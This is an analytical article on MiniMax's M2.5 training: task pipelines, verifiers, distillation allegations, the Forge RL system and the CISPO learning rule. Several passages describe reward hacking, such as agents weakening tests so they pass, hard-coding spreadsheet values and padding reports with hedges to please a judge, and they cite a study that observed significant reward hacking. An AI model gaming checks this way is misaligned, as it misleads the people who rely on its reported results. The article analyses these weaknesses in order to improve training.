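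Both the repair loop and the difficulty filter could introduce errors. An agent that has to get a test to pass can either correct a mistake in the test or make the test less strict. A low pass rate may mean that a task is hard or that it is broken. Nearly every model will fail a test that requires an output file not mentioned in the instructions, so a filter that selects for low pass rates will tend to keep that task. Building tasks from pull requests offers some protection, because a human's fix is known to pass the tests, but in Terminal-Gym a model writes both the test and the final wording of the task.

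### Search answers that need evidence

For the search tasks, MiniMax starts with a question that is easy to look up and makes it harder by obscuring the names in it. In the January example, an agent starts from Brazil's national football team and moves to the 1950 World Cup, then to the referee George Reader, who later chaired an English club, and finally to the 1976 FA Cup final, which that club won. The rewritten question refers to the tournament only as a World Cup with an unusual format and no knockout stage. It describes the final as a second-division club's win over a top-division club, and it leaves out a player's age at death, which would be easy to search for.

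The original questions took an average of 7.9 turns of reasoning to solve, and the rewritten ones took 9.9. MiniMax used this rewriting method for M2.1.

According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, each question also comes with a specification of the evidence needed, and MiniMax accepts an attempt only if the answer rests on material the model retrieved. A model that remembers the 1976 final from pre-training and gives the right name without retrieving that evidence still fails. This rule is meant to stop the model from learning to produce plausible answers from memory.

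However, a retrieved page may contain the right name without supporting the claim, or may be wrong. Making the clues vaguer can also let a second answer fit, and the verifier would then penalize a model that found it. A judging model scores long reports with no single correct answer on accuracy, transparency, treatment of uncertainty and disclosure of risks. It could easily reward cautious phrases whether or not the caution is warranted.

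### Spreadsheets, slides and documents

MiniMax often creates spreadsheet questions by starting from the answer. An agent performs a series of operations on a real workbook, and the pipeline uses the result to generate a question that those operations answer. A related method runs real financial tools and then generates questions from their output. Each answer can therefore be checked against the workbook or the tool output.

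To score an attempt, an external program recalculates the formulas in the model's workbook and compares the cell values with those in a reference workbook. MiniMax's Excel benchmark for M2.5 also works cell by cell. This comparison is precise and takes little compute, but it doesn't always show how the model got a number. If a sheet lists sales of 120 and 80 and the model has to add a total, the formula `=SUM(B2:B3)` gives 200, and so does typing "200" into the cell. Both pass, although the typed number will be wrong as soon as somebody changes a sale. The checker could catch this by altering the sales and recalculating. For work that can reasonably take several forms, such as a workbook reconstructed from a written document, MiniMax uses a rubric or a judging agent instead.

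The pipeline checks that the code for making the slides runs, and it checks their layout against simple rules. An agent judges whether the deck serves its purpose, and a visual model scores an image of the finished slides. A good-looking deck with a wrong figure in it could do well on most of these checks.

Reports, memos and similar documents have no single reference answer. MiniMax generates tasks from public lists of occupations, with supporting files and several versions of each request, some more specific than others. The rubric covers good and bad behaviour, critical errors, depth of reasoning and suitability for the region. A further pass removes attempts containing invented data or references. How well this works depends largely on whether the judging model can recognize an invented reference.

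MiniMax built its office training data around **GDPval**, a public set of office tasks from OpenAI, and the training corpus includes a usable subset of GDPval's own tasks. MiniMax's office benchmark, GDPval-MM, is based on the same set. If M2.5 trained on those tasks, the benchmark partly measured performance on familiar material. MiniMax's description of the corpus, published in May, covers the series as a whole, so it is unclear whether M2.5 trained on the GDPval tasks.

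### Which of these M2.5 had

The same uncertainty applies to much of the detail, because the technical report covers every model up to M2.7. The announcements from January and February narrow it down:

| Data | Connection to M2.5 |
|---|---|
| GitHub pull requests | Firm: MiniMax described the pipeline for M2.1 and gave a larger count for M2.5 |
| Apps checked by an agent | Very likely: M2.1 already had them |
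| Obscured search questions | Very likely: M2.1 already had them, though the evidence rule appears only in May |
| Office tasks | Partial: the February announcement mentions data built with professionals, without describing the pipeline |
| Stack Overflow terminal tasks | Unclear: described only in May |
| Spreadsheet and slide pipelines | Unclear: described only in May |
| New full-stack repository data | Probably absent: MiniMax credits it for M2.7's gain over M2.5 on NL2Repo |

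MiniMax also writes that the data for M2.5 and M2.7 added new kinds of tasks in search, tool use and machine-learning engineering, but it doesn't say which tasks were added for which model. According to the February Forge post, M2.5's training mixed reasoning, general questions and agent tasks throughout, because training on one kind after another can make a model worse at what it learned earlier.

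### Whose attempts the model copied

Reinforcement learning works badly when the model almost never succeeds, because it has few successes to learn from. MiniMax therefore begins with **supervised fine-tuning**, in which the model learns to reproduce example attempts. The examples cover conversation, reasoning, code and office work. In the agent examples, the model reasons, acts, reads the result and reasons again, rather than doing all its thinking at the start.

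MiniMax gets these examples by generating many attempts, keeping those that score well and cleaning what remains. The verifiers therefore influence the model twice, first by selecting the examples it learns to imitate and later by helping to set its rewards. A checkout that appears to save orders but doesn't could be kept as an example and later rewarded.

For reasoning problems, MiniMax collects several correct solutions to each question. It found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem rose steadily with the number of solutions per question, which suggests that the model was learning methods it could reuse. For conversation, it picks the best of several candidate answers.

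MiniMax took the example attempts in its search, office, finance and slide data from "a rotating set of strong teacher models" while varying the scaffold, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. For slides, it preferred teachers whose designs looked good. Training one model on another's output is called **distillation**. MiniMax doesn't name the teachers, which could be its own models, other companies' open-weight models, closed models such as Claude, or a mixture.

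Distillation is common and often uncontroversial, as when developers use a large model of their own to train a smaller, cheaper one. It is more controversial when they use a competitor's model and the competitor's terms forbid it.

### Anthropic's allegation

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after the M2.5 announcement, Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, about four fifths of the three companies' total. It alleges that the exchanges went through fraudulent accounts and services that resell access, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. MiniMax allegedly targeted agentic coding, tool use and tool coordination.

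The 13 million exchanges are enough to matter. If each were one step in a 70-step coding task, they would make up roughly 190,000 complete attempts. Anthropic doesn't break the exchanges down, so the number of usable attempts could be far lower. Anthropic also says that distillers in general may want a model to write new tasks for reinforcement learning. If MiniMax used Claude this way, Claude could have contributed to environments as well as examples, but Anthropic doesn't say that MiniMax did so.

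Anthropic attributes the campaign to MiniMax based on the requests' metadata and evidence from the infrastructure behind them. It says the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. It also says it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

That last detail, if accurate, is hard to explain as ordinary use by unrelated customers. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has a motive to publicize the matter, because it competes with MiniMax and used the same statement to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

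Anthropic doesn't name the MiniMax model or the new Claude model. The description fits M2.5, which came out shortly after Claude Opus 4.6, but it also fits M2.1, which followed Claude Opus 4.5 by about a month. The allegation is therefore stronger evidence about MiniMax's methods in general than about M2.5.

Anthropic's account also matches MiniMax's only in part. MiniMax mentions teacher models for search and office work, which could overlap with Anthropic's claim about tool use. The coding section of the technical report mentions no outside teachers, though coding is the area Anthropic puts first. MiniMax has confirmed that it distilled strong models for the M2 series, but the claims that Claude was one of them and that MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to reach it remain allegations.

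MiniMax does not seem to have answered at the time. The technology news site TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly or to requests for comment when its article appeared. Dolphin Research's summary of the results call, published on 2 March, doesn't mention the subject either, though it may have left things out. A company facing possible legal claims has good reason to say little, so MiniMax's silence isn't an admission.

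The existing replies come from others and concern other cases. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who responded to a later accusation against Alibaba by attributing such claims to American anxiety about technological dominance. After accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

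Some of the disagreement is about what should count as wrongdoing. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the February accusation for Fortune, placed it in a longer debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. TechInformed quotes Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, as calling the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry". This is a fair point about distillation as a technique, but a less persuasive defence of fake accounts, if MiniMax used them. Anthropic's legal options are probably limited. Model output may not qualify for copyright in the United States, so a claim would depend mainly on the terms of service.

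In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) further alleged that MiniMax set up a service reselling access to AI models through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service reportedly offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this selection that MiniMax created the service to collect customers' exchanges for training. A simpler commercial motive is also possible, since Chinese developers who can't buy Claude directly may well pay a reseller. Anthropic gives no number of exchanges or starting date for the service, so the allegation can't be tied to M2.5.

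## Forge, the system that ran the reinforcement learning

Forge is the software MiniMax used to run M2.5's reinforcement learning. It gives tasks to agents, records what the model reads and writes, updates the weights from the results and sends the new weights out for the next attempts. MiniMax says Forge processed millions of samples a day during M2.5's training, with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens.

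*The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines a sample as a single step, consisting of the context the model received and the reply it wrote. A 70-step repair of the online shop therefore produces 70 samples. If the daily figure uses the same definition, a million samples would equal about 14,000 such repairs.

### Speed, stability and variety

An attempt at a simple task can end within seconds, while an attempt at a hard one may run for hours. If the trainer waits for every attempt in a batch, expensive processors sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. If it trains on whatever finishes first, it gets mostly short, easy tasks at the start and a cluster of hard ones later, which can shift the model's weights in one direction and then back.

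MiniMax connected many scaffolds to Forge, which together use thousands of tool-call formats, because its tests had shown that performance differed greatly from one scaffold to another. Rewriting each scaffold to suit the trainer would take a lot of work, and the rewritten version might not behave like the product customers use.

MiniMax calls this conflict between throughput, stability and flexibility an "impossible triangle". MiniMax writes Forge's goal as a product:

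training yield = throughput × sample efficiency

Throughput is the number of tokens processed per second, and sample efficiency is the average improvement from each sample. Doubling throughput gains nothing if sample efficiency halves. The variance of the updates must also stay below a limit for every agent. MiniMax gives no values for any of these terms, so the formula mainly shows the company's priorities.

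### One repair, from request to new weights

Suppose Forge gives the model the shop's crash on empty baskets.

1. The scaffold starts in a sandbox with the shop's code and sends a request to the **gateway server**, much as it would to a commercial model service.
2. The gateway passes the request to the **rollout engine**, which runs the current version of M2.5. The model's reply, a request to search the code for "basket", goes back the same way.
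3. The agent continues in the same way until the attempt ends and the tests determine its reward.
4. The **data pool**, a store spread over many machines, collects the records while other attempts are still running.
5. The **training engine** takes records from the pool, calculates how to change the weights and sends the updated weights to the rollout engine.

The data pool sits between the two engines, so the rollout engine can keep generating attempts while the training engine works on earlier ones. But this means some of the training data is out of date. If an attempt takes an hour and the weights change every ten minutes, the model learns partly from a version six updates old. Researchers call such data **off-policy**, and too much of it can make training unstable. The learning rule corrects for some of the difference between the old and current versions.

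MiniMax says it balanced throughput against off-policy data, but it gives no maximum age for a sample. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's open training system ROLL does set a maximum, and it discards a sample if the weights have advanced too many versions since the sample began.

### What the trainer can see

With a **white-box agent**, the rules for managing context are part of the training framework. If the agent drops old search results once the context reaches a certain length, Forge can use that rule to rebuild the exact context the model had before each reply. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* adds that Forge can "backpropagate through context transformation operations". This probably means that Forge trains on the contexts these operations produce, because backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight affected the result, can't pass through the deletion of text.

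With a **black-box agent**, Forge has access only to the requests that reach the gateway and the replies that go back. Each request contains the full context for that step, so it makes a usable sample together with its reply, even if the scaffold has summarized its history, rewritten it or handed part of the job to another agent. MiniMax trained an OpenCode agent entirely in this way, along with agents that cut their context drastically, and reports consistent improvements.

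MiniMax presented M2.5's SWE-bench Verified results on Droid and OpenCode as a test of "out-of-distribution" scaffolds, meaning ones unlike those in training. If the OpenCode agent in training resembled the one in the test, the 76.1% on OpenCode is weak evidence of how M2.5 performs on unfamiliar scaffolds. That score is also the lowest of MiniMax's three on the benchmark, so training in a scaffold evidently doesn't remove all of its disadvantages.

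There is better public evidence that black-box training works. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, describe an open system from NVIDIA that also places a gateway between an unmodified scaffold and the model. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in four scaffolds on 293 tasks and measured its scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Scaffold | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
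| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The model improved most in Codex, whose tools and instructions were probably the least familiar to it. The gain in Qwen Code was three problems out of five hundred. Xu and colleagues tested each trained model only in the scaffold it had trained in, so these results don't show whether the skill carries over to other scaffolds, as MiniMax claims it does for M2.5.

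They also saw significant reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the job properly, when they trained on single requests and gave each one the final reward of the whole attempt. They blamed noisy credit, since a long attempt contains many requests and all of them receive the same reward, whether or not they helped. MiniMax also trains on single steps, but says it can still assign credit over the whole attempt.

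A black-box system also has to record the model's exact tokens. The scaffold handles text, and tokenizing that text again may produce different tokens. A name such as `emptyBasket` might become two tokens where the model wrote three, and the trainer would then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. Xu and colleagues avoid this by copying the tokens as the model generates them, as do the systems in *MOLT* (2026), *ClawGym II* (2026) and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). MiniMax criticizes designs that tie the agent closely to tokens, but it doesn't explain how Forge keeps an exact record of them.

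### Training with a context that changes

As search results and old reasoning pile up, a model gets worse at picking out what matters, even before its context window is full. MiniMax calls this "context rot", and context management is meant to limit it.

However, a model may handle context management badly if it wasn't trained with it. In MiniMax's setup for the web-research test BrowseComp, the scaffold discards the whole history once it exceeds 30% of the maximum context, or about 59,000 tokens. A model that had always kept its full history during training would suddenly have to continue without its earlier notes.

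Forge therefore applies context management during training as well. If *s* is the current context, *a* the model's reply and *o* the result from the tool, the next context is

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*, *o*)

In the simplest agent, *f* adds the reply and the result to the end of the context. In others, it may also delete, shorten or rewrite earlier material. The model can request these changes, or the scaffold can impose them. The model's later replies then start from the altered context, and its reward depends on how well it works with that context.

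MiniMax says that M2.5 learned to anticipate these changes and keep important information. In a scaffold that keeps only recent messages, for example, a model could learn to repeat the location of the bug in each reply so that it isn't lost when older messages are removed. Training with these changes is a sensible way to prepare a model for long tasks, but MiniMax hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

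### Ten tasks and a window of three

Forge uses **windowed FIFO**, a version of "first in, first out", to decide which attempts to train on next. Tasks wait in a queue, and the training engine can take finished attempts in any order, but only from a window at the front. The window moves forward only when the engine takes the oldest task.

Suppose ten tasks start together and have these durations:

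| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 40 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 6 | 30 | 4 | 120 | 8 | 3 |

The training engine updates the weights each time it has two attempts. Ignoring the time the update itself takes, the three schedules would run as follows:

| Update | Strict order | First finished, first used | Window of three |
|---|---|---|---|
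| 1 | Tasks 1, 2 (minute 40) | Tasks 10, 7 (minute 4) | Tasks 2, 3 (minute 10) |
| 2 | Tasks 3, 4 (minute 90) | Tasks 2, 5 (minute 6) | Tasks 1, 5 (minute 40) |
| 3 | Tasks 5, 6 (minute 90) | Tasks 9, 3 (minute 10) | Tasks 6, 4 (minute 90) |
| 4 | Tasks 7, 8 (minute 120) | Tasks 6, 1 (minute 40) | Tasks 7, 9 (minute 90) |
| 5 | Tasks 9, 10 (minute 120) | Tasks 4, 8 (minute 120) | Tasks 10, 8 (minute 120) |

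The window starts with tasks 1, 2 and 3. By minute 10 the engine has taken tasks 2 and 3, but then it has to wait for task 1, even though tasks 5, 7, 9 and 10 have finished. It takes task 1 at minute 40. Since it has already taken tasks 2 and 3, the window moves to tasks 4, 5 and 6, and the engine can take task 5 straight away.

In strict order, the engine is idle for 40 minutes. If it uses whatever finishes first, it makes three updates in ten minutes, but all six attempts come from tasks that took ten minutes or less, and the two longest tasks arrive together at the end. For the shop, this might mean a lot of practice on one-line fixes, followed by all the difficult repairs at once. With the window, the engine can still make an early update, and it includes the 40-minute task in the second update and the 90-minute task in the third.

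In every schedule, the last update uses attempts that began under the original weights, four updates earlier. If the engine uses attempts in the order they finish, the last update always gets the longest ones, so the hardest tasks also supply the most outdated data. This gets worse in a real run, where new tasks keep joining the queue. *LoongSage* (2026), a paper on an open training system from Baidu, warns that without a window, a long attempt may stay unfinished through any number of weight updates while short ones are used for training.

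The window can range from one task, which means strict order, to the whole queue, which means taking whatever finishes first. MiniMax's example, also used here, is 30% of the queue, but the company publishes no results for other sizes. Baidu took the rule and its name from Forge for its own system, but sets the window to one training batch, reasoning that a much larger window is little better than none. By that standard, 30% would suit a queue of about three batches.

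Windowed FIFO limits the age of the data only indirectly, because it controls which attempts the engine takes, not which ones it starts. Baidu's system also offers a stricter policy that prevents a task from starting if it is too far ahead of the oldest one still waiting. This keeps the data fresher, but one slow attempt can hold up the whole system.

### Computing a shared history once

Each step of an attempt repeats the history before it, and attempts at the same task share at least the opening instructions. Training on every sample separately therefore processes the same tokens repeatedly. **Prefix tree merging** avoids this by computing a shared history once and attaching the different continuations to it as branches.

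Suppose an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of history while working on the shop, and the training data contains 50 continuations of 500 tokens each.

- Processed separately: 50 × (100,000 + 500) = 5,025,000 tokens
- Merged: 100,000 + 50 × 500 = 125,000 tokens

Merging cuts the number of tokens by a factor of about 40. With M2.5's architecture, it would cut the number of operations by a factor of about 35, because attention for each new token still covers the whole history.

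The result should be the same as with separate processing. A token's computation depends only on earlier tokens, so the values computed for the history are the same however many branches follow it. The software prevents the branches from attending to one another, then separates them to calculate each one's contribution to the update. In practice, doing the arithmetic in a different order causes small rounding differences. *Tree Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method from the Chinese company Kuaishou and reports that the training loss, the quantity training tries to reduce, differed by around 1% at most.

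MiniMax reported a speedup of "approximately 40x" at the launch and "up to 40×" in May. The later wording is better because the speedup depends on how much the samples overlap. If a fraction *p* of the tokens is repetition, merging can speed up training by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), so a 40-fold speedup requires an overlap of 97.5%. In examples of real coding attempts, Wang and colleagues found overlaps between 28.0% and 88.7%, which allow speedups of at most 1.4 and 8.8 times. Across a full set of attempts, they measured average speedups of 6.2 and 6.3 times on two models, close to the maximum of 6.5.

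Part of the gap probably comes from the teams' different baselines. Wang and colleagues compare their method with a system that already treats an unbroken conversation as one sequence, so there is less repetition to remove. MiniMax's baseline treats every step as a separate sample. If a 70-step attempt adds the same number of tokens at each step, processing the steps separately takes (1 + 2 + … + 70)/70 = 35.5 times as many tokens as processing the finished conversation once. An ordinary long attempt could therefore come close to the 40-fold figure, but only compared with a very wasteful method.

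Even then, the time saved may be much smaller. Xu and colleagues compared merging with training on each request separately. Merging cut the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time for three training steps from 189.5 minutes to 35.2, a speedup of 5.4 times.

MiniMax's figure also applies only to training. According to *Let It Flow*, generating the attempts often accounts for about 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning. If generation took 70% of the time, training took the rest, and the two ran in turn, making training 40 times faster would make the whole process only about 1.4 times faster.

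Merging also makes it practical to train on every branch instead of choosing one. Wang and colleagues trained one model on whole trees and another on only the longest path through each. The first scored 28.8 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the second scored 20.9. This result supports MiniMax's decision to keep the separate branches that context management creates.

### Generating attempts faster

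MiniMax also sped up the rollout engine, in three ways.

The engine uses multi-token prediction, in which drafting modules propose tokens for the main network. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the main network, so fixed drafting modules would become less accurate over time. Forge keeps training them to match the main network's most probable tokens.

Forge separates prefill, in which the model processes a request, from decoding, in which it writes the reply one token at a time. When both stages run on the same processors, one agent's 100,000-token request can delay the replies to many others. Forge can also divide the work among processors differently for each stage.

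Forge keeps the attention keys and values from earlier steps in a shared cache for reuse. For 100,000 tokens, they take up about 25 GB at 16 bits per number, so moving them between machines is slow. Forge's scheduler weighs the time needed to move them against the wait for a machine that already has them.

MiniMax doesn't report how much time each of these saves.

### What outsiders can check

MiniMax hasn't released Forge's code or said how many processors the reinforcement learning used, how long it ran or how many updates it made. It also hasn't published **ablations**, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its effect. M2.5 had new tasks as well as a new training run, so outsiders can't tell how much of its improvement came from the scheduling, the variety of scaffolds or the data.

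Open systems make it possible to judge the methods, if not MiniMax's use of them. They also show that several of the ideas were not new in February 2026:

| System | Published | What it shares with Forge |
|---|---|---|
| *Tree Training* | November 2025 | Computes shared histories once |
| ROLL, in *Let It Flow* | December 2025 | Trains through a gateway that leaves context management to the agent |
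| *Polar* | May 2026 | Trains unmodified scaffolds as black boxes |
| *LoongSage* | October 2026 | Offers black-box training and Forge's window rule |

Agent Lightning, another open system from 2025, had already separated the agent from the trainer. Windowed FIFO is more likely to be MiniMax's own contribution, since *LoongSage* credits Forge for it.

Baidu's system also gives an idea of how much time running the two engines simultaneously can save. In a controlled test, it was up to 1.40 times as fast as alternating between generation and training on the same processors, which is useful but far less than a 40-fold gain.

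The other published experiments used much smaller models than M2.5, with 4 billion parameters in *Polar* and about 30 billion in *Tree Training*. Baidu has released its code and its tested training settings, so other developers can try Forge's window rule on their own models. To repeat M2.5's training, they would still need MiniMax's tasks and settings, and an unknown amount of computing power.

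## The learning rule and the rewards

Forge's training engine updated M2.5's weights using a learning rule called CISPO, short for "Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization". MiniMax had introduced the rule in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the paper on an earlier model.

### One token under two rules

In reinforcement learning, the model is the **policy**, because it determines how likely each next token is. Training raises the probability of tokens from attempts that went better than expected and lowers it for tokens from attempts that went worse. The **advantage** measures how much better than expected an attempt went, and is negative if it went worse.

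The **probability ratio** corrects for data generated by older weights. It is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it.

Suppose the model has fixed the shop's empty-basket bug and seems about to finish, but then writes "Wait", finds that the discount calculation reads the same total, and fixes that too. The tests pass. "Wait" had a probability of 0.02 when the model wrote it, and after a few updates the current weights give it 0.10. The current model would write "Wait" here 0.10/0.02 = 5 times as often, so an exact correction would count this example five times.

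Exact corrections can become too large. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and can outweigh the rest of the update. The 2026 paper *UP* argues that uncapped ratios on rare, well-rewarded tokens inevitably make training unstable. Learning rules therefore limit the ratio, and CISPO differs from older rules mainly in how it treats a token whose ratio exceeds the limit.

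The standard older rule is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). For each token, it multiplies the ratio by the advantage, does the same with the ratio held between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, and uses the smaller result. With a typical *ε* of 0.2 and an advantage of 1, the two results for "Wait" are 5 and 1.2, so PPO uses 1.2. Training follows the gradient, which measures how the objective responds to small changes in the weights. Such changes leave the value for "Wait" at 1.2, so its gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing more to training, even though it helped to save the repair.

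CISPO keeps the gradient and caps its weight. With a cap of 3, chosen here for illustration, "Wait" counts three times. The table gives the size of each token's push on the weights, for advantages of +1 and −1:

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |

PPO drops a token from the update once its probability has moved far enough in the direction set by the advantage. This is meant to stop the model from moving too far on old data, but it affects rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never go over the upper limit, because raising its probability to 1 would give a ratio of only 1.11. "Wait", with a probability of 0.02, reaches the limit at 0.024, a ratio of 1.2.

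GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but calculates the advantage from several attempts at the same task, subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and that of each failed attempt is about −0.58. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit, typically to 1.28, so "Wait" would stop contributing to the update at a probability of 0.0256 instead of 0.024.

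### The full objective

CISPO tries to maximize

*J*(*θ*) = E[ (1/*N*) × Σᵢ Σₜ sg(*r̂*ᵢₜ) × *Â*ᵢₜ × log *p*ᵢₜ ]

where *r̂*ᵢₜ = min(*r*ᵢₜ, 1 + *ε*). The symbols are:

- *θ* is the model's current weights.
- E is the average over tasks and over the groups of attempts that the older weights made at each task.
- *i* numbers the attempts in a group, and *t* numbers the tokens in an attempt.
- *N* is the total number of tokens in the group.
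- *p*ᵢₜ is the probability that the current weights give the token, given everything before it.
- *r*ᵢₜ is the token's probability ratio, and *r̂*ᵢₜ is the ratio after capping.
- *ε* sets the cap, so *ε* = 2 gives the cap of 3 used above.
- *Â*ᵢₜ is the advantage.
- sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the software to treat the capped ratio as a fixed number. The weights can then raise the objective only by changing log *p*ᵢₜ.

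MiniMax's version also has a lower limit of zero. It never applies, since a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative.

### The evidence from M1

MiniMax designed CISPO after GRPO had failed to bring out long reasoning in M1. Its experiments suggested that clipping was the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, but the untrained model rarely wrote them, and their ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch. MiniMax reused each batch for 16 rounds of updates, so such a word could count in the first round and be clipped from the other fifteen. DAPO's looser clipping limit did not help enough.

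To compare the rules, MiniMax applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model on mathematics problems, without first training it on example solutions. After the same number of training steps, the model trained with CISPO scored higher on the AIME 2024 competition than those trained with GRPO and DAPO. It matched DAPO's score in half the steps.

This is a large gain, but it comes from one model and one 30-question competition, and mathematics problems don't involve tools. The paper also says that M1's hybrid attention made the clipping problem worse, which might mean M2.5, with full attention, had less to gain. But Qwen2.5-32B also uses full attention, and it still improved.

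CISPO alone did not keep M1 stable. As MiniMax raised the output limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000, the later parts of long answers turned into garbled text. *MiniMax-M1* attributes this to failed attempts, which grew longer much faster than successful ones. CISPO averages over tokens, so longer attempts carry more weight. If a success has 1,000 tokens and a failure has 9,000, 90% of the terms in the sum come from the failure, and they all push probabilities down. MiniMax weighted attempts more equally, lowered the cap and limited the size of updates. It also stopped any answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

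### Independent tests and criticism

The largest outside comparison, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted a curve to each run to estimate the highest score it would eventually reach and how quickly it would get there.

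In the first comparison, CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO and came out slightly ahead of GSPO, a rule from Alibaba that uses one ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token. But after Khatri and colleagues added their other improvements, switching back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same and only slowed progress. The curve's steepness exponent was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If both runs needed the same amount of computing to get halfway, four times that amount would bring CISPO to 94% of the possible gain and DAPO to 92%. Much of CISPO's early lead may therefore reflect weaknesses elsewhere in the training recipe that other changes can also fix.

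CISPO had the practical advantage of needing little tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results, whereas DAPO's final score depended heavily on its limit. GSPO was also easy to tune, but several of its runs suddenly got worse partway through. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not fix the problem. This favours CISPO for M2.5, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

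This study compared only three rules of this kind and found that two performed almost equally well. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it cites the study as finding that CISPO had the best eventual performance of the past year's algorithms.

The study left agent tasks to future work. *ARLArena* (2026) tested them, with much worse results for CISPO. With CISPO, the model improved quickly at first, but training collapsed around step 130. GSPO did best, beating GRPO by 13.3% on average. The paper attributes the collapse to aggressive updates, which result from keeping tokens that PPO would drop.

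The two studies disagree about which rule is stable, and *ARLArena* is closer to M2.5's use. However, MiniMax reports that rewards kept converging throughout M2.5's training, and it used CISPO again for M4. The company used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning, and its *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes work at the scale of 10,000 processors. MiniMax would be unlikely to build a run of that size around a rule that usually collapses. CISPO may work for long agent tasks only with the right cap and safeguards. MiniMax hasn't published the cap it used for M2.5.

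In theory, correcting each token by its own ratio is also not enough, because the current model might have been unlikely to reach that point in the text at all. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that an exact correction would also multiply by the ratios of all the earlier tokens. If each of 1,000 earlier tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the missing factor would be about 21,000. Nobody could train on weights that large, so rules such as GRPO and CISPO leave the factor out and accept some bias. CISPO's cap adds a little more bias, which *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges. Keeping the data fresh limits the bias from the missing factor, because the ratios then stay close to 1.

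### Who gets the credit

The learning rule needs an advantage for every token. Because a single test result for a whole attempt gives only noisy credit, MiniMax adds two further rewards. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the reward for a step is

*r* = *α* × process + *β* × speed + task

The **task reward** is for completing the task, such as passing the tests. The **process reward** is for how the model works along the way, with penalties for mixing languages and badly formed tool calls and credit for well-structured reasoning. The **speed reward** is higher for attempts that finish sooner. The coefficients *α* and *β* set how much the process and speed rewards count.

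To get the advantage, MiniMax adds up the rewards from the current step to the end, which it calls **reward-to-go**, and subtracts a **baseline**. A step can't affect rewards that came before it, so leaving them out removes noise. The baseline stands for the result one would have expected anyway. Suppose the repair takes four steps, a malformed tool call costs 0.1 and the baseline is 0.6. Leaving out speed, the advantages are:

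| Step | Reward | Reward-to-go | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the code for "basket" | 0 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 2. Write a malformed tool call | −0.1 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 3. Correct the total | 0 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| 4. Finish, and the tests pass | 1 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The malformed call still has a positive advantage, because the attempt succeeded. Training discourages it only because similar attempts with a correct call at that point get a higher advantage, +0.4. The search in step 1 loses the same 0.1, although nothing was wrong with it. Without the penalty, all four steps would get the same credit, whether they solved the problem or wasted time. The process reward therefore helps with faults that a program can spot at once. It does little to identify the step that fixed the bug, so the model has to learn that from many attempts.

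MiniMax's two accounts of the advantage don't match. The February post on Forge writes it as

*Â*ₜ = Σ (speed + task) − *B*

where the sum runs from step *t* to the end and *B* is the baseline. This leaves out the process reward and both coefficients, although the same post describes the process reward in words. The May report puts all three parts into the sum. The likeliest explanation is that the February formula was simplified, but MiniMax may also have changed the method between M2.5 and M2.7.

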